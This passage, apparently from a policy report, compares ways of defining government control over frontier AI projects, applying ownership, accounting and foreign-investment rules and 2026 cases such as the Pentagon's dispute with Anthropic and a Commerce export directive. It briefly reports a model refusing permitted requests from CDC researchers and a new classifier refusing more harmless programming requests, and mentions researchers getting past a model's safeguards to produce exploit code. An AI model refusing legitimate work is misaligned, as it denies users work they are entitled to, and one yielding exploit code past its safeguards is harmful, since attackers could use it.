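Once a project is government-led, Anderson-Samways and Delaney give "primary control" to whichever agency takes most of the start, stop and deployment decisions. This majority rule is closer to Luise's half-of-decisions test than to their own test for government leadership, and it has some of the same problems. It is unclear whether an agency needs a majority of both the start-stop decisions and the deployment decisions, or only a majority of the combined total. If the Department of Energy decides everything about training and the Department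 of Defense decides everything about deployment, neither has a majority of both kinds. If the two kinds are combined, the result depends on how many separate decisions each department happened to take.

Two workshop participants disagreed about a similar case, in which the Department of Defense helps with a project at a Department of Energy facility, and about which department would have ultimate control. With the majority rule, forecasters would know what to look for in such a case, but they would still have to guess how the departments would divide the decisions.

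### Taking over a finished model

The result of the start-stop-and-acquire test depends heavily on when the government steps in. Suppose the government takes over a private company that is building the first AIR-10. If the takeover happens before the final project begins, and the project then runs in what is now a government laboratory, the case counts as a government laboratory. If the takeover happens during the project and the work moves to a government laboratory, the case counts as nationalization. If the takeover happens the day after the system reaches the threshold, the project is not government-led.

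In the last case, the government may own the company, employ its staff and hold the only copy of the model. It can decide how to use the model and whether to build a more powerful one. For most questions about the future, this government has far more control than one that can stop a training run and will receive one of several copies. The test excludes the government that owns the company because a private firm was in charge when the system was built.

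Nationalization during the project also makes it unclear what "start" requires. The firm may have begun the training run without the government deciding whether or when it would begin. Since Anderson-Samways and Delaney include nationalization among their five forms, they presumably regard authority over the rest of the run as sufficient. But then a takeover one day before the system reached the threshold would meet the definition and a takeover one day after would not, although the government would have had almost no influence on development in either case. Requiring the government to have held its authority for some minimum part of the project would help, but the choice of minimum would also be open to dispute.

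Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition excludes a government that acquires an AIR-10 system after its development. They write that participants "rightly pointed out" that this might happen. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed and officials had recognised its strategic importance. Several also thought the government might care more about later thresholds, nearer to superintelligence. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that future research could cover governments that acquire AIR-10 without developing it, or that build or acquire the first superintelligence after missing the first AIR-10.

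### Sharing the stop decision with an ally

The test was written for one government, so it is less clear how to apply it when two governments share the decision to stop. If stopping a run requires both to agree, the United States cannot stop it alone and should fail the start-stop condition. If either can stop it, the United States can end any run but cannot keep one going if the other government stops it. Whether the United States then "decides" when development stops depends on whether deciding includes the power to continue.

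Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed proposal that can be used to test this view. Nine founding countries would run the project, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and the proposal does not list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could apparently order one by itself. But the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The switches are meant to let allies prevent the United States from taking full control, unlike the engineer's power to pause a run until a board reviews it. Allowing an American official to override the switches would defeat that purpose.

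The United States would fail the acquisition condition even on a generous reading of the start-stop condition. If technically feasible, the proposal would encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight countries. Deployment would also need a two-thirds majority of the votes, and the 52% held by the United States would not be enough.

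The US government therefore does not lead this project, which is a defensible result because its allies could prevent it from using the model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommend preparing for both US-government-led and purely private development, but a project under nine governments is neither. A forecaster who wants to know whether governments in general will control advanced AI would have to treat the nine as a single group. That group would meet this definition, because together the nine could start and stop training and use the finished model.

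## Third view: control follows ownership and formal rights

On the third view, forecasters should use the written rules that statisticians, accountants and regulators already use to decide who controls a company, instead of inventing a definition for AI. A government then controls a project if it controls the company or joint venture that runs the project, through votes, board seats, vetoes or contractual powers.

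Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, so there is little reason to suspect they were tuned to produce a preferred forecast. Officials have already applied them to many firms that are hard to classify. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, counted 381 government-controlled corporations at the end of 2025, including subsidiaries. The evidence is also mostly in documents, such as share registers, company charters and contracts, which two people who disagree about a case can check.

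Experience doesn't remove all disagreement. The IMF's *GFSM 2014 update Proposed Recommendations Document* warns that two countries can apply the same principles to similar organisations and classify them differently. The warning is about a related question, whether a body the government already controls is a public company or part of the government itself, but it suggests that written rules still leave room for judgement.

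### Eight indicators from the national accounts

The System of National Accounts, last updated in 2025, is the international standard for measuring a country's economy. Statisticians use it to decide whether a company belongs to the public sector. The UN Statistics Division's draft of the relevant chapter defines control as the ability to determine a company's general corporate policy, meaning its main financial and operating policies. The draft gives eight indicators to consider. The right-hand column applies them to an AI company.

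| Indicator | What points to government control | What it might look like in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Public bodies together hold a majority of the votes | A sovereign fund and a state pension fund hold 30% each |
| Board | The government can appoint or remove most of its members | Officials fill five of nine seats |
| Key staff | The government chooses the top executives, where its control of the board is weak | The chief executive needs a minister's approval |
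| Key committees | Officials form a majority on a committee that sets main policies | A release committee with mostly official members |
| Golden shares and options | Special rights let the government determine general policy | A special share that lets the government set the training budget |
| Regulation | Rules so tight that they dictate how the company does its business | A licence that prescribes each stage of development |
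| Dominant customer | All sales go to public bodies, and the company could not choose otherwise | A laboratory that may sell only to the military |
| Lending | The government attaches conditions that a bank normally would not | A loan for data centres that also restricts research |

One indicator can be enough to establish control, or several weak ones can establish it together. The UN Statistics Division accepts that this requires judgement, and asks only that statisticians judge similar cases the same way.

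A majority of votes settles most cases, but a smaller stake can be enough when other shareholders don't vote. Suppose the government holds a share s of the votes, and a fraction t of the remaining votes is cast, all against it. The government wins if s is greater than (1 − s)t, or equivalently if s is greater than t/(1 + t). If 60% of the other votes are cast, the government needs just over 37.5%. With full turnout, it needs more than half. Because the stake needed depends on who else owns shares and how active they are, the national accounts set no minimum below 50% that guarantees control.

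The definition leaves day-to-day management and technical judgements to the company. The UN Statistics Division gives the example of a corporation that certifies aircraft as safe to fly. The government may set the safety criteria while the corporation decides whether each aircraft meets them. Similarly, officials could write the standard for a safe AI model while the company's engineers decide whether a particular model meets it. Under this definition, the government could control the company without deciding on any release. This is a problem for anyone worried about a particular release, because the engineers' judgement may be the decision that matters.

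Under the half-of-decisions test, a regulator that must approve everything could count as controlling every company it licenses. The regulation indicator helps with this problem because, in the national accounts, laws that apply to a whole industry do not normally amount to control of the firms in it. A company also keeps control of its own policy if it can refuse government money and business. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 would therefore count as evidence that the government did not control the company, however much the refusal harmed it.

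Emergency powers are harder to classify. If a golden share lets the government determine general policy only in certain circumstances, the company joins the public sector when those circumstances arise. But statisticians should also judge a company by the government's powers under normal conditions, leaving aside wars and natural disasters. It's unclear how to apply both rules to a golden share that takes effect when a company builds AGI, because the trigger date may matter most to a forecaster but conditions then may be far from normal.

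### Accounting rules on sole and joint control

Accountants have to decide when a parent company must include another company in its own accounts. Under the international standard IFRS 10, as summarised in IAS Plus' *IFRS 10 — Consolidated Financial Statements*, an investor controls a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It has existing rights that let it direct the "relevant activities", the ones that significantly affect the company's returns.
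- Its own returns vary with how the company does.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

An investor with only protective rights fails the first condition. These rights protect the holder's interests but don't let it run the business, as when a lender can forbid the sale of a factory that secures its loan. In this report's terms, IFRS 10 requires directing power, so a few vetoes are not enough.

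The conditions about returns fit governments badly, because a government might direct an AI project for national security and take no profit from it. Use of the finished model is arguably a return, but the relevant activities would still be chosen by their financial effect. Whether a model refuses to help with weapons could matter a great deal to the public but barely affect the company's income. An adaptation of IFRS 10 should probably keep the first condition, replace "affect returns" with something like "affect safety or security", and drop the other two conditions. Unlike the original, the adapted test would not have been tried by accountants on thousands of firms.

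The companion standard, the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 11 Joint Arrangements*, covers shared control. Under this standard, joint control exists only when the parties that share control have agreed by contract that decisions about the relevant activities need their unanimous consent. In the earlier example, the American firm, the United States and Canada each have one vote on the board. If the important decisions need all three votes, the three have joint control. If two votes are enough, they don't, because any one of them can be outvoted.

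Joint control can also arise from a voting threshold. Suppose a government has 45% of the votes in a joint venture, an AI firm has 35% and a cloud provider has 20%. If a decision needs 75%, the government and the firm must both agree and don't need the cloud provider, so in effect they have joint control. If the threshold falls to 60%, the government can pass a decision with either partner. It can still block any decision, but no fixed pair has to agree, so joint control disappears unless the contract names a pair whose consent is necessary. The government doesn't control the venture alone either, since it always needs another party's votes.

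This is roughly the "control by mutual consent" missing from the half-of-decisions test, and a forecaster could use it without adopting the rest of the accounting rules.

### Power that nobody has used

A United States government committee reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, and it needs to know when a foreign buyer gains control. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a company. This power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, a special share or other means.

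The rule lists ten kinds of important decision, and several would matter in an AI company. These include closing or substantially altering research facilities, major spending, significant contracts, hiring and dismissing people with access to critical technology, and policies for handling confidential technical information, which would presumably cover model weights. The list does not include decisions about how a model should behave, but it extends to "similarly important matters".

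Some powers do not amount to control by themselves. A minority investor may block the sale of all the company's assets, or stop the company from making contracts with its majority owner, without being treated as a controller. These protections keep the majority from cheating the minority. Worked examples in the eCFR show where the boundary falls:

| What the investor holds | Does it control the company? |
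|---|---|
| 7% of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13%, one of seven board seats and the standard minority protections | No |
| 20%, with a permanent agreement to stay passive and two standard protections | No |

The investor with 9% controls the company through vetoes, so blocking power can be enough here. IFRS 10 is much stricter. The difference makes sense because the rules have different purposes. A security committee makes a serious mistake if it overlooks a dangerous investor, but mostly just loses time if it reviews a harmless one. If accountants treated every investor with a veto as a parent company, company accounts would be misleading.

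Several parties can control the same company under the American rule. In one example, two passive partners each hold 49% of a partnership and a general partner holds 2%. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone has control. If the passive partners can also veto major investments and choose who represents the partnership on the boards of the companies it invests in, all three have control. A forecaster who used this rule would have to allow "yes" answers on both government control and company control at the same time.

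### Intel and US Steel

In 2025 the US government took holdings in two large American manufacturers, on very different terms. In August it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most shareholder votes. It also received an option to buy about 5% more, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

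The government holds one golden share in US Steel and no ordinary shares. It received the golden share in June, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the rest of the company. The share lets the government veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production abroad, closing some plants early and cutting promised investment.

The American rule on foreign investment doesn't apply to the US government's own holdings, but one can ask how it would treat a foreign investor with the same rights.

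| Holding | National accounts | IFRS 10 | Foreign-investment rule, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% of Intel, no board seat | No control | No control | Probably no control |
| Golden share in US Steel | Probably no control | No control | Probably control |

The Intel stake fails each test for much the same reason. The government has a lot of shares but has promised not to use most of its votes. The stake is also just under the 10% at which the national accounts treat one company as having some influence over another. If the government used its option, it would pass 10% but still be far from control. The result is least certain under the foreign-investment rule, because the passive investor in the worked example has given up all control, whereas the government's promise to Intel has exceptions.

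US Steel is harder to classify. Closing plants and making major investments are both on the foreign-investment rule's list, and the vetoes go well beyond the standard protections for minority investors, so a foreign investor with the same rights would probably count as a controller. In the national accounts, a golden share doesn't indicate control by itself. The government would have to be able to determine US Steel's general policy, and a power to keep plants open probably isn't enough for that. The case against control is clearest under IFRS 10, because the government can't direct the company and the share gives it no stake in the profits.

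The government has far more control over US Steel than over Intel when measured by blocking power, and none of the other tests shows more control over Intel. It can stop US Steel from doing several things its owner might want to do, while at Intel it mostly votes as the board recommends. Ranking the two companies by percentage of shares would therefore give the wrong order. But the government can't order US Steel to build a new type of furnace, and a similar golden share in an AI company would not let it order a training run.

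### Proposals for shares in AI companies

In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for public ownership through a 50% levy that companies would pay in stock. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds).

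These ideas were at different stages, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether the shares would carry votes. This matters because a government with non-voting shares would receive part of the profits without having any say in decisions.

A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights is too small to give the government control. By the formula above, it could win a contested vote only if no more than about 5% of the other votes were cast. Special rights could change this. Under the foreign-investment rule, an investor with 7% and the power to terminate significant contracts is a controller, and an investor with 5% and the same power probably would be too. If the companies gave the funds 5% each and a veto over the sale of model weights abroad, the veto would matter more than the shares.

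Sanders's 50% levy could give the government near-certain voting control or a large minority stake, depending on how companies pay it. If shareholders hand over half of their existing shares, the government holds 50%. It then can't pass anything if every other shareholder votes against it, but it wins if a few of them don't vote. If a company instead issues new shares equal to half of those that already exist, the government holds 50 of every 150 shares, or a third. If all the other shareholders who vote oppose it, the government wins only if their turnout is below 50%.

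Trump's word "partnership" could describe almost any of these arrangements. Whether the US government owns shares in a leading AI company and whether it controls one should be separate forecast questions, and the second should specify the votes, board seats and vetoes required for control.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Wide public ownership can also keep governments out of management. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments and their citizens. Governments would set the rules for the companies, which would manage their own research and decide what to sell and to whom.

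Bostrom's main reason is that laws protecting property are well established and may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a government that tries to seize the company. Rival states can also buy shares instead of racing, which gives them part of the profits and some say in the company. Bostrom thinks this would only somewhat reduce their incentive to build their own systems, and he grants that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He compares this with a nationalised American project, which would leave out the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere.

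In the version with a single American company, any one country could hold up to some high limit, perhaps 20%. No country would then control the company alone, but three countries with 20% each could control it by voting together. In a similar case under the foreign-investment rule, five foreign investors who together hold half of a company control it only if they have an arrangement to act together. A cap on each country's holding therefore protects the company's independence only while the largest holders do not act together.

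A shareholder's portion of the profits can differ from its portion of the votes. Bostrom gives the example of class A shares with one vote, class B with ten and class C with 1,000, all with a share of the profits. If a company had 999 class A shares and one class C share, and each earned the same profit, a government that bought every class A share would receive 99.9% of the profits. It would still lose any vote in which the class C shareholder opposed it, by 1,000 to 999. Deciding who may hold class C shares therefore affects control much more than setting the limit on foreign ownership. Bostrom suggests that some class C shares could go to the company's founders and other key parties.

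The American government would keep considerable blocking power in this model. It could forbid unsafe products, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. It would give up other powers, for example by promising not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. Bostrom would prefer to have those promises in laws and treaties, but would accept informal pledges. The difference matters because the foreign-investment rule counts unused power, and a treaty that makes seizure unlawful removes a power that a president's pledge would leave in place.

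Under national accounts rules, laws that apply to a whole industry normally don't count as government control. This distinction is hard to apply if only one company builds AGI, because a law for the industry would then affect only that company. Statisticians would have to judge whether the rules were so tight that they dictated how the company worked. Bostrom expects that regulation might be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, and that the government might need to place its own people inside the company or set up an oversight board. If such a board could settle the company's main policies, and officials held most of the seats, there would be a good case for classifying the company as part of the public sector even if the government never bought a share.

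### Owners without power, and power without ownership

The obvious objection to the third view is that a government can easily own most of a company without controlling it, or have considerable control over a company in which it owns nothing. It could, for example, hold most of the shares but have no say in decisions because the shares are non-voting. As an example of control without ownership, Bostrom points to American defence manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin. The government typically has no direct stake in them, but it is their main customer, controls security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners and places its own employees in their factories. He concludes that it has more control over them than over most other private companies.

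This objection works against a definition based only on ownership percentages, but much less well against the actual tests, which also cover rights. Defenders of the third view can fairly say that it always included formal rights. Under the tests, the general partner with 2% controls the partnership, and the investor with 20% and an agreement to stay passive controls nothing. The national accounts also have an indicator for dominant customers, so a manufacturer that sold only to the military, and had no choice about it, would probably count as publicly controlled, while one with a substantial civilian aircraft business usually would not.

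The reply is less convincing when the government directs one project inside a company that does many other things. The UN Statistics Division requires statisticians to assign each organisation as a whole to one economic sector. Suppose a private firm sells a popular chatbot and also uses a tenth of its staff to train a secret model under close government direction. A forecaster who applied the national accounts test would report no government control, even if officials made every important decision about the secret model. The foreign-investment rule has a similar problem, since it defines control by who decides important matters for the company. A joint venture set up only for the project would avoid this problem, because the project and the organisation would be the same. Without one, the forecaster would have to apply the lists of rights to the contract instead of the company, and would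 lose some of the benefit of a ready-made test.

It's also difficult to include informal power in these tests while still relying on documents, which is what made them attractive. The foreign-investment rule covers indirect power and "other means", so it could in principle apply to a firm that obeys officials because it fears losing their business. But a share register wouldn't show that fear, so an investigator would need to learn what executives expected to happen if they refused. A strict reading of the documents would miss the pressure for early access to models that the Cairo Review essay describes, but if the reading is loose enough to catch it, two careful people could easily disagree about the same company.

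## Fourth view: control is a matter of degree and needs no ownership

The fourth view counts government pressure that doesn't appear in ownership records. In 2024 the AI policy researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gradually gain control of the leading AI companies through many separate policy measures, probably without needing to own them. They called this soft nationalization. In their account, the government keeps adding measures until its national security concerns are satisfied, and takes over the companies only as a last resort.

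Cheng and Katzke were arguing against the prediction that the government would merge the leading laboratories into a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They thought this unlikely partly because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. A seizure would therefore be expensive and would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress. They also expected officials to worry that ending private competition would lose the United States its lead. Their main reason was that they thought the government could get what it wanted with much less trouble.

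Cheng and Katzke distinguish between owning a laboratory and controlling it. In total nationalization, the government takes full ownership and full control. In soft nationalization, it gains control over what the laboratory does while the owners keep their shares. A government could approve a laboratory's training runs, vet its staff and choose its customers without holding any shares. However, their list of measures also includes buying shares, up to a complete buyout, so they appear to treat ownership as one of many ways to gain control.

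### Sorting the measures by decision

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures by type of policy, such as limits on computing power or rules for staff. Most groups range from mild to severe measures. Grouping the measures by the decision they affect instead makes it easier to compare this view with the other three.

| Decision | Milder measures | Stronger measures |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Contracts for particular tools, joint research | Special taxes, a cap on investors' returns |
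| Start of training | Reports on large training runs | A licence for each large run, central allocation of computing power |
| Stopping | Inspectors based at the laboratory | A ban on runs above a certain size, a government switch that can shut down an active system |
| Intended behaviour | Official advisers to the company's leaders | Mandatory human oversight of certain actions by the AI |
| Security | Reports of security incidents | Security clearances and travel limits for key staff |
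| Access to weights | Early access to models for officials | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Deployment | Reports on how customers use a model | Licences for particular uses, or bans on them |
| Transfer to others | Disclosure of major customers | Official approval of large contracts, a government agency as sole distributor |

A few measures don't belong in any one row because they change who makes all the other decisions. These include seats on the board, government approval of chief executives, and a joint committee of officials and company managers that runs the laboratory.

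The mild measures mostly give the government information. Licences, bans and limits give it blocking power. Only a few measures give it directing power, mainly the joint committee, control of the board, appointing executives and merging a laboratory into a federal agency. A government could therefore adopt many of the listed measures and still be unable to order a training run.

Some early readers objected that "nationalization" is a misleading word for the milder measures. Governments regulate most industries heavily, and nobody calls those industries nationalized. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits many of the individual measures badly, especially monitoring. But they don't say where ordinary regulation ends and soft nationalization begins. This omission matters little to someone who only wants to describe a trend, but it is a serious problem for a forecaster who has to say whether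 soft nationalization has happened.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of this view because the lawsuit put so many of the details on the record. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes fairly clearly what each side could do. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, came from its own usage policy and were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and it had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

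In practice, then, the Pentagon had more power over deployment than the contract gave it, but it could not make Anthropic accept new terms. In autumn 2025 it asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The court noticed that the two threats contradict each other, since using the Act would mean treating the company as essential to national security, while applying the label would mean treating it as a danger.

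They also involve different kinds of power. The label blocks a company's products from military work but leaves the company free to build what it likes and sell it elsewhere. An order under the Defense Production Act would have tried to direct the company. It is unclear how far such an order could have gone. The Act's power to put a government contract first would not obviously have helped, since the Pentagon wanted different terms, not faster delivery. Anthropic also believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An order to supply the existing model would not have made it more reliable, and an order to train a better one would have been a much larger step.

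Hegseth chose the label. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal label followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts. In March, a judge in California blocked the government's measures while that case continued, but Anthropic could not get the other label suspended, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

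On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had broken the law by going much further than that.

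The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority found it enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude might constrain military operations. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

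The two courts read some of the same facts differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the majority in Washington treated this as evidence that the model might be unreliable in a military operation. The California court pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the Washington court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. According to the California record, a deployed model can be replaced only by a newly trained one, which the Pentagon tests before use.

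The most important finding for control may be that the second label resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. If that reasoning survives, the government can lawfully exclude an American supplier because its terms of use conflict with what officials want. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes this as a possible expansion of a power that people had associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

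Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon could not direct any of Anthropic's decisions. It could stop using Claude and, under the label that survived, bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic still decided what to train, what terms to offer and which civilian customers to serve.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order in June interfered much more with Anthropic's business. On 9 June, the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the department barred all foreign nationals from both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use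 of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could do the same. This is the company's own account, and it can't be compared with the department's concern because the department's letter gave no details.

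Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The government could legally block only foreign users, but its order in effect withdrew both models worldwide.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could affect development too, by limiting who could work on the models. Anthropic was still free to start, stop or redesign its training runs.

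Anthropic worked with officials on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. As a result, when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it refused more requests than it had before the government blocked it.

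The return had conditions. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials expanded early access to important new models, provide technical staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. The company said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals, so not all of them should be counted as concessions.

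The government could block deployment during those weeks, and it gained some influence over the models' safeguards by setting terms for the models' return. Anthropic decided how to build the classifier and still made all decisions about training and about its other models. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

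### The June 2 order and the September accord

The executive order of 2 June 2026 relied on companies' consent. It created the voluntary review of models before release and a clearinghouse in which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Because the review is voluntary, it gives officials information but no power to direct or block a release.

Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department showed that it could shut down a released model by other means. By the end of the month, Anthropic had publicly promised roughly the kind of early access that the order invites companies to offer. It is impossible to tell how much of this Anthropic would have offered anyway, since it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. OpenAI had meanwhile complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, although Sam Altman posted that the process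 was not quite what the company considered optimal.

The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary too. Leading technology companies promised internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such an accord gives the government no legal power to direct or block a training run or a release, and the companies still make both decisions. It could matter more if officials later treated a broken promise as grounds for using some other power, as Lutnick's letter explicitly allows with Anthropic's commitments.

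### Does blocking power amount to control?

These events can support two conclusions. One is that the government had only blocking power, which is much less than control. A firm that cannot release one model can build another, sell to other customers or wait. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. It set a deadline, threatened to use the Defense Production Act and imposed a label that put a large part of the company's business at risk. Anthropic still refused, which suggests that the government did not have control in the usual sense.

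The distinction also matters to anyone who hopes a government will steer AI towards a useful purpose. Suppose officials want a system unusually good at defending hospitals from cyberattacks. Even if they block every other system, they will get this one only if a firm chooses to build it.

The other conclusion is that counting orders misses most of the government's power, because firms change their behaviour to avoid receiving one. Suppose going along with a request would cost a firm C, ignoring it would lead the government to act with probability p, and the action would cost the firm L. A firm that cares only about money goes along if

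p × L > C

Suppose a delayed launch would cost a firm $50 million and a ban would cost it $1 billion. If refusing to delay carries a 10% chance of a ban, the expected loss from refusing is $100 million, so the firm delays. The government never issues an order, and a list of formal decisions would record the release date as the private company's own choice.

This also makes court cases a biased sample. When a threat works, there is usually nothing to sue over, so the best-documented cases are mostly those in which a company resisted. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Some may have had no objection to the terms, and others may have decided that objecting was too expensive, but their contracts would not show the difference.

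Anthropic itself makes a version of this argument in its petition for a rehearing, warning that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June directive as further punishment for the earlier dispute. The government's stated reason was the Amazon report, and no public evidence settles whether the directive was also meant as punishment. Either way, companies that believe refusing one department may lead to trouble with another will expect to lose more by refusing.

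The government made the same kind of complaint about Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, although it had asked only to keep two limits on use and could not technically enforce either. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This worry is reasonable because a commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse. But anyone who counts Anthropic's two limits as control should also count the government's power to shut down a model.

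The inequality helps explain why threats worked in some cases and not in others. A later release date or an extra reporting duty is a fairly small burden, so even a modest threat can be enough to make a company accept it. The Pentagon, however, wanted Anthropic to drop the two limits, which Anthropic believed would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. A company that means this will accept very large losses. A veto therefore gives the government some directing power, but mainly over things the firm values less than what the government can take away.

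A threat to cut off a supplier is also less believable when the government wants the supplier's next product. On 4 March, the day after the formal label, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials were discussing collaboration on an earlier Mythos model. Court rulings can also weaken a threat, because a company has less to fear from a measure that judges are likely to strike down.

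Counting only formal orders understates government control, but a definition that included executives' every unspoken fear would be impossible to apply. A reasonable compromise is to give the government partial credit when a company changes its plans after an explicit request or accepts conditions in return for permission. That would cover OpenAI's limited release and Anthropic's commitments. It would leave out cases where executives were afraid but officials had asked for nothing, so the score would still somewhat understate government control.

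### Can anyone forecast a matter of degree?

A forecaster may object that a graded definition of control can't be turned into a question with a clear answer. Anderson-Samways and Delaney rejected graded definitions partly for this reason. Cheng and Katzke describe three imaginary scenarios with low, medium and high government control, but give no rule for deciding which label fits a new case. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event in 2026 and still disagree about whether control had gone from low to medium.

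The answer is to score each decision separately, using rules fixed in advance. Suppose the government gets 1 for directing a decision if it can order a particular outcome, ½ if it can get part of what it wants by setting conditions, and 0 otherwise. It gets 1 for blocking if it can in practice prevent the whole activity, ½ if it can prevent part of it, and 0 otherwise. The table applies these rules to the June directive, from the order on 12 June to the agreement that ended it. It leaves out the government's powers under other laws.

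| Decision | Directing | Blocking | What Anthropic still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 0 | 0 | How to raise and spend money |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | When to train new models, and on what design |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 | Whether to end a run early |
| Intended behaviour | ½ | 0 | How to build the new classifier, and what else the models should do |
| Security | ½ | 0 | How to find and fix security risks |
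| Access to weights | 0 | ½ | Which American staff could work with the models |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | Everything about its other models |
| Transfer to others | 0 | 1 | Nothing, where foreign recipients were concerned |
| **Average** | **0.13** | **0.31** | |

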